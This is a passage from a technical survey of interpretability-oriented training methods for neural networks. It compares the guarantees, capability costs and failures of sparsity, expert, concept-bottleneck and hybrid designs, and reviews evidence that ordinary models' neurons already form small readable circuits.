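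Reconstruction error weights all parts of an activation vector equally. Suppose the vector is (10, 1) and only the second number affects the model's answer. Reconstructing it as (10, 0) gives a squared error of 1 but loses the number that affects the answer, while reconstructing it as (0, 1) gives an error of 100 and leaves the answer unchanged.

A method with lower reconstruction error can still be less faithful to the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a transcoder with a version of the layer that kept only the strongest neuron activations and added a learned linear correction to the output. The transcoder reconstructed the layer's original output more accurately but changed the model's predictions more.

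The share of a prediction that comes from concepts describes only the final sum, not the layers that activated the concepts. This share tended to rise with compute in the Steerling-8B experiments, but it can't detect concept leakage.

Human ratings measure whether an explanation makes sense to people, not whether it describes the network correctly. Barez and colleagues warn that rewarding explanations for being easy to understand can favour persuasive ones over faithful ones. They suggest measuring how much better people predict a model's behaviour when they have the explanation. If people predict 60% of outputs correctly without the explanation and 75% with it, its utility is 0.15. The house-price study of EXPO came close to this test, because participants had to use the explanations to change a prediction.

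### Guarantees, costs and failures by family

Researchers use different units even for reductions in capability. A 3.5% rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.035 in the loss, but it can't be converted into a drop in benchmark accuracy or a need for more compute. The table therefore gives each figure as researchers reported it.

| Family | Guaranteed | Only encouraged | Capability cost | Largest scale tested | Known failure |
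|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties on activity | Nothing | Few active neurons, or uncorrelated or selective ones | From almost none for L1 with ReLU to 3 perplexity points | 2 billion parameters from scratch, 8 billion in fine-tuning | Weaker activations instead of fewer; uncorrelated but polysemantic neurons |
| Penalties on connections | Nothing | Short wiring, separate modules or similar neighbours | From half a point of accuracy to a quarter of all accuracy | About 125 million parameters from scratch; Gemma in fine-tuning | A tidy layout of polysemantic neurons |
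| Penalties on explanations and concept locations | Nothing | A short tree, local line or chosen direction that fits | Small in small tests | A four-layer language model | Internals stay opaque, or training satisfies only the measuring tool |
| SoLU and TopK | TopK: at most k active neurons per token | One feature per neuron | 3.5% higher perplexity, or eight times as many neurons | About 50 billion parameters for SoLU, tens of millions for TopK | Dead neurons; with SoLU, LayerNorm restores suppressed features |
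| Expert models | Unselected experts stay off | One role per expert or neuron | About one to two benchmark points for Monet | About 4 billion parameters | Unused experts and experts with mixed meanings |
| Readable components | An exact sum for one layer, step or input | Parts that people recognize | From almost none to about four points of accuracy | 1.6 billion parameters | The rest of the network stays opaque |
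| Weight sparsity | A fixed number of nonzero weights | Small circuits and clear neurons | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Pruning can find unfaithful circuits |
| Labelled concepts | Strict bottleneck: only concept scores reach the answer. Steerling-8B: the parts add up | Concepts that match their names and drive the prediction | About 11% below similar models, partly for other reasons | 8 billion parameters | Leakage, and information that bypasses the concepts |
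| Hybrids without concept labels | Coefficients, curves or gradient paths of a set form | Stable coefficients, few curves or clean separation | About ten times the training time for KANs, 5 to 6% more compute for gradient routing | 5 billion parameters for subject modules, far less for the others | Opaque coefficients, inaccurate formulas or mixed knowledge |

A large model in the scale column does not always mean that the method improved interpretability at that size. The L1 models with 2 billion parameters were not tested for interpretability, and the 64-layer SoLU model showed no clear gain over an ordinary one. In their survey of intrinsic interpretability, Gao and colleagues note that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scales.

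None of the guarantees covers meaning, and they tend to be weaker in the largest models. Weight sparsity restricts every matrix, but only in small models. Steerling-8B, a larger model, guarantees only an exact sum.

### Readable neurons in ordinary models

The best evidence for the view that ordinary training already produces enough structure comes from the subject-verb agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues. They tested each circuit by itself and also fixed its activations at their averages, which should remove the model's preference for the correct verb. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features in the same model had to be about as large.

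Measuring neurons instead of the MLP layer's output closed only part of the gap with autoencoders. The rest of the gap came from how neurons were ranked. Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies each neuron's activation by its effect on the answer, estimated by treating each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier.

For an input of 2, the SiLU function multiplies by 0.88 and outputs 1.76. RelP keeps the 0.88 fixed, so it assigns the input a contribution of $2\times0.88=1.76$, which equals the output. Using the ordinary slope at that point, 1.09, would give a contribution of 2.18. Errors like this can build up over many layers. The researchers used RelP only to rank the neurons and ran the final tests on the unmodified model.

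Some of these neurons also had understandable roles. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that influenced Llama's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the group of neurons for Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

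Sparse circuits can also form in models that weren't trained to be sparse. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, using many neurons. The circuits then tended to shrink while performance stayed roughly the same. In the finished Pythia-1B, 18 of its 131,072 MLP neurons and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal. These same components also worked on sentences from Wikipedia.

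The shrinking was not steady. Yao and colleagues counted the neurons needed for at least half of the full effect in Pythia-1B and found 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The model also switched to a different attention head during training, so an explanation of an early version would have been wrong for the finished model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders and found many features that nearly duplicated a single neuron, with closely matching input and output directions. In late layers, these features often accounted for about half of all feature activity or more. They were also the features most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder with a new seed. Only about 22,000 of one transcoder's million features reappeared, which is close to the 20,480 units in the original layer if each neuron's positive and negative activations are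 counted separately.

### What this implies for training

These results weaken the argument that researchers must change training because ordinary neurons are useless for analysis. A developer who wants to know which neurons drive a known, simple behaviour can often find out without retraining the model or losing any capability.

Ordinary neurons that match autoencoder features aren't necessarily as readable as neurons in a network trained for interpretability, because autoencoders' own failures make them a modest standard. In direct comparisons, networks trained for interpretability have often done better than ordinary ones. Weight-sparse transformers, for example, had much smaller circuits. The use of MLP outputs can't explain that difference, because Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured neurons after the nonlinearity. They also learned which nodes to keep, and according to Barez and colleagues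 such methods usually find smaller circuits than attribution does. The Sparse Transformer's neurons were also easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model of the same width.

A short list of neurons also doesn't explain a behaviour by itself. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and the 100,000 connections make the problem worse. Agreement is also a simple behaviour, and a few hundred neurons may not be enough for a more complex one like deception.

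Polysemanticity also persists. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found three polysemantic neurons at work in one layer and no neuron just for red. This is a bigger problem for ruling out an unknown behaviour than for finding the causes of a known one, because an auditor would have to account for a neuron's weak and unusual responses as well as its strongest ones. Researchers have not shown that auditors can do this for specially trained neurons.

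Ordinary models may also be getting easier to interpret as developers change their architectures for other reasons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLP layers and mixture-of-experts designs favour sparse neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched 20.1% of their two-word phrases, while neurons in dense models matched almost none. A new training method therefore has to beat a stronger baseline than many earlier studies used. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping roughly the 64 strongest neurons for each token and treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units when comparing neurons with learned features.
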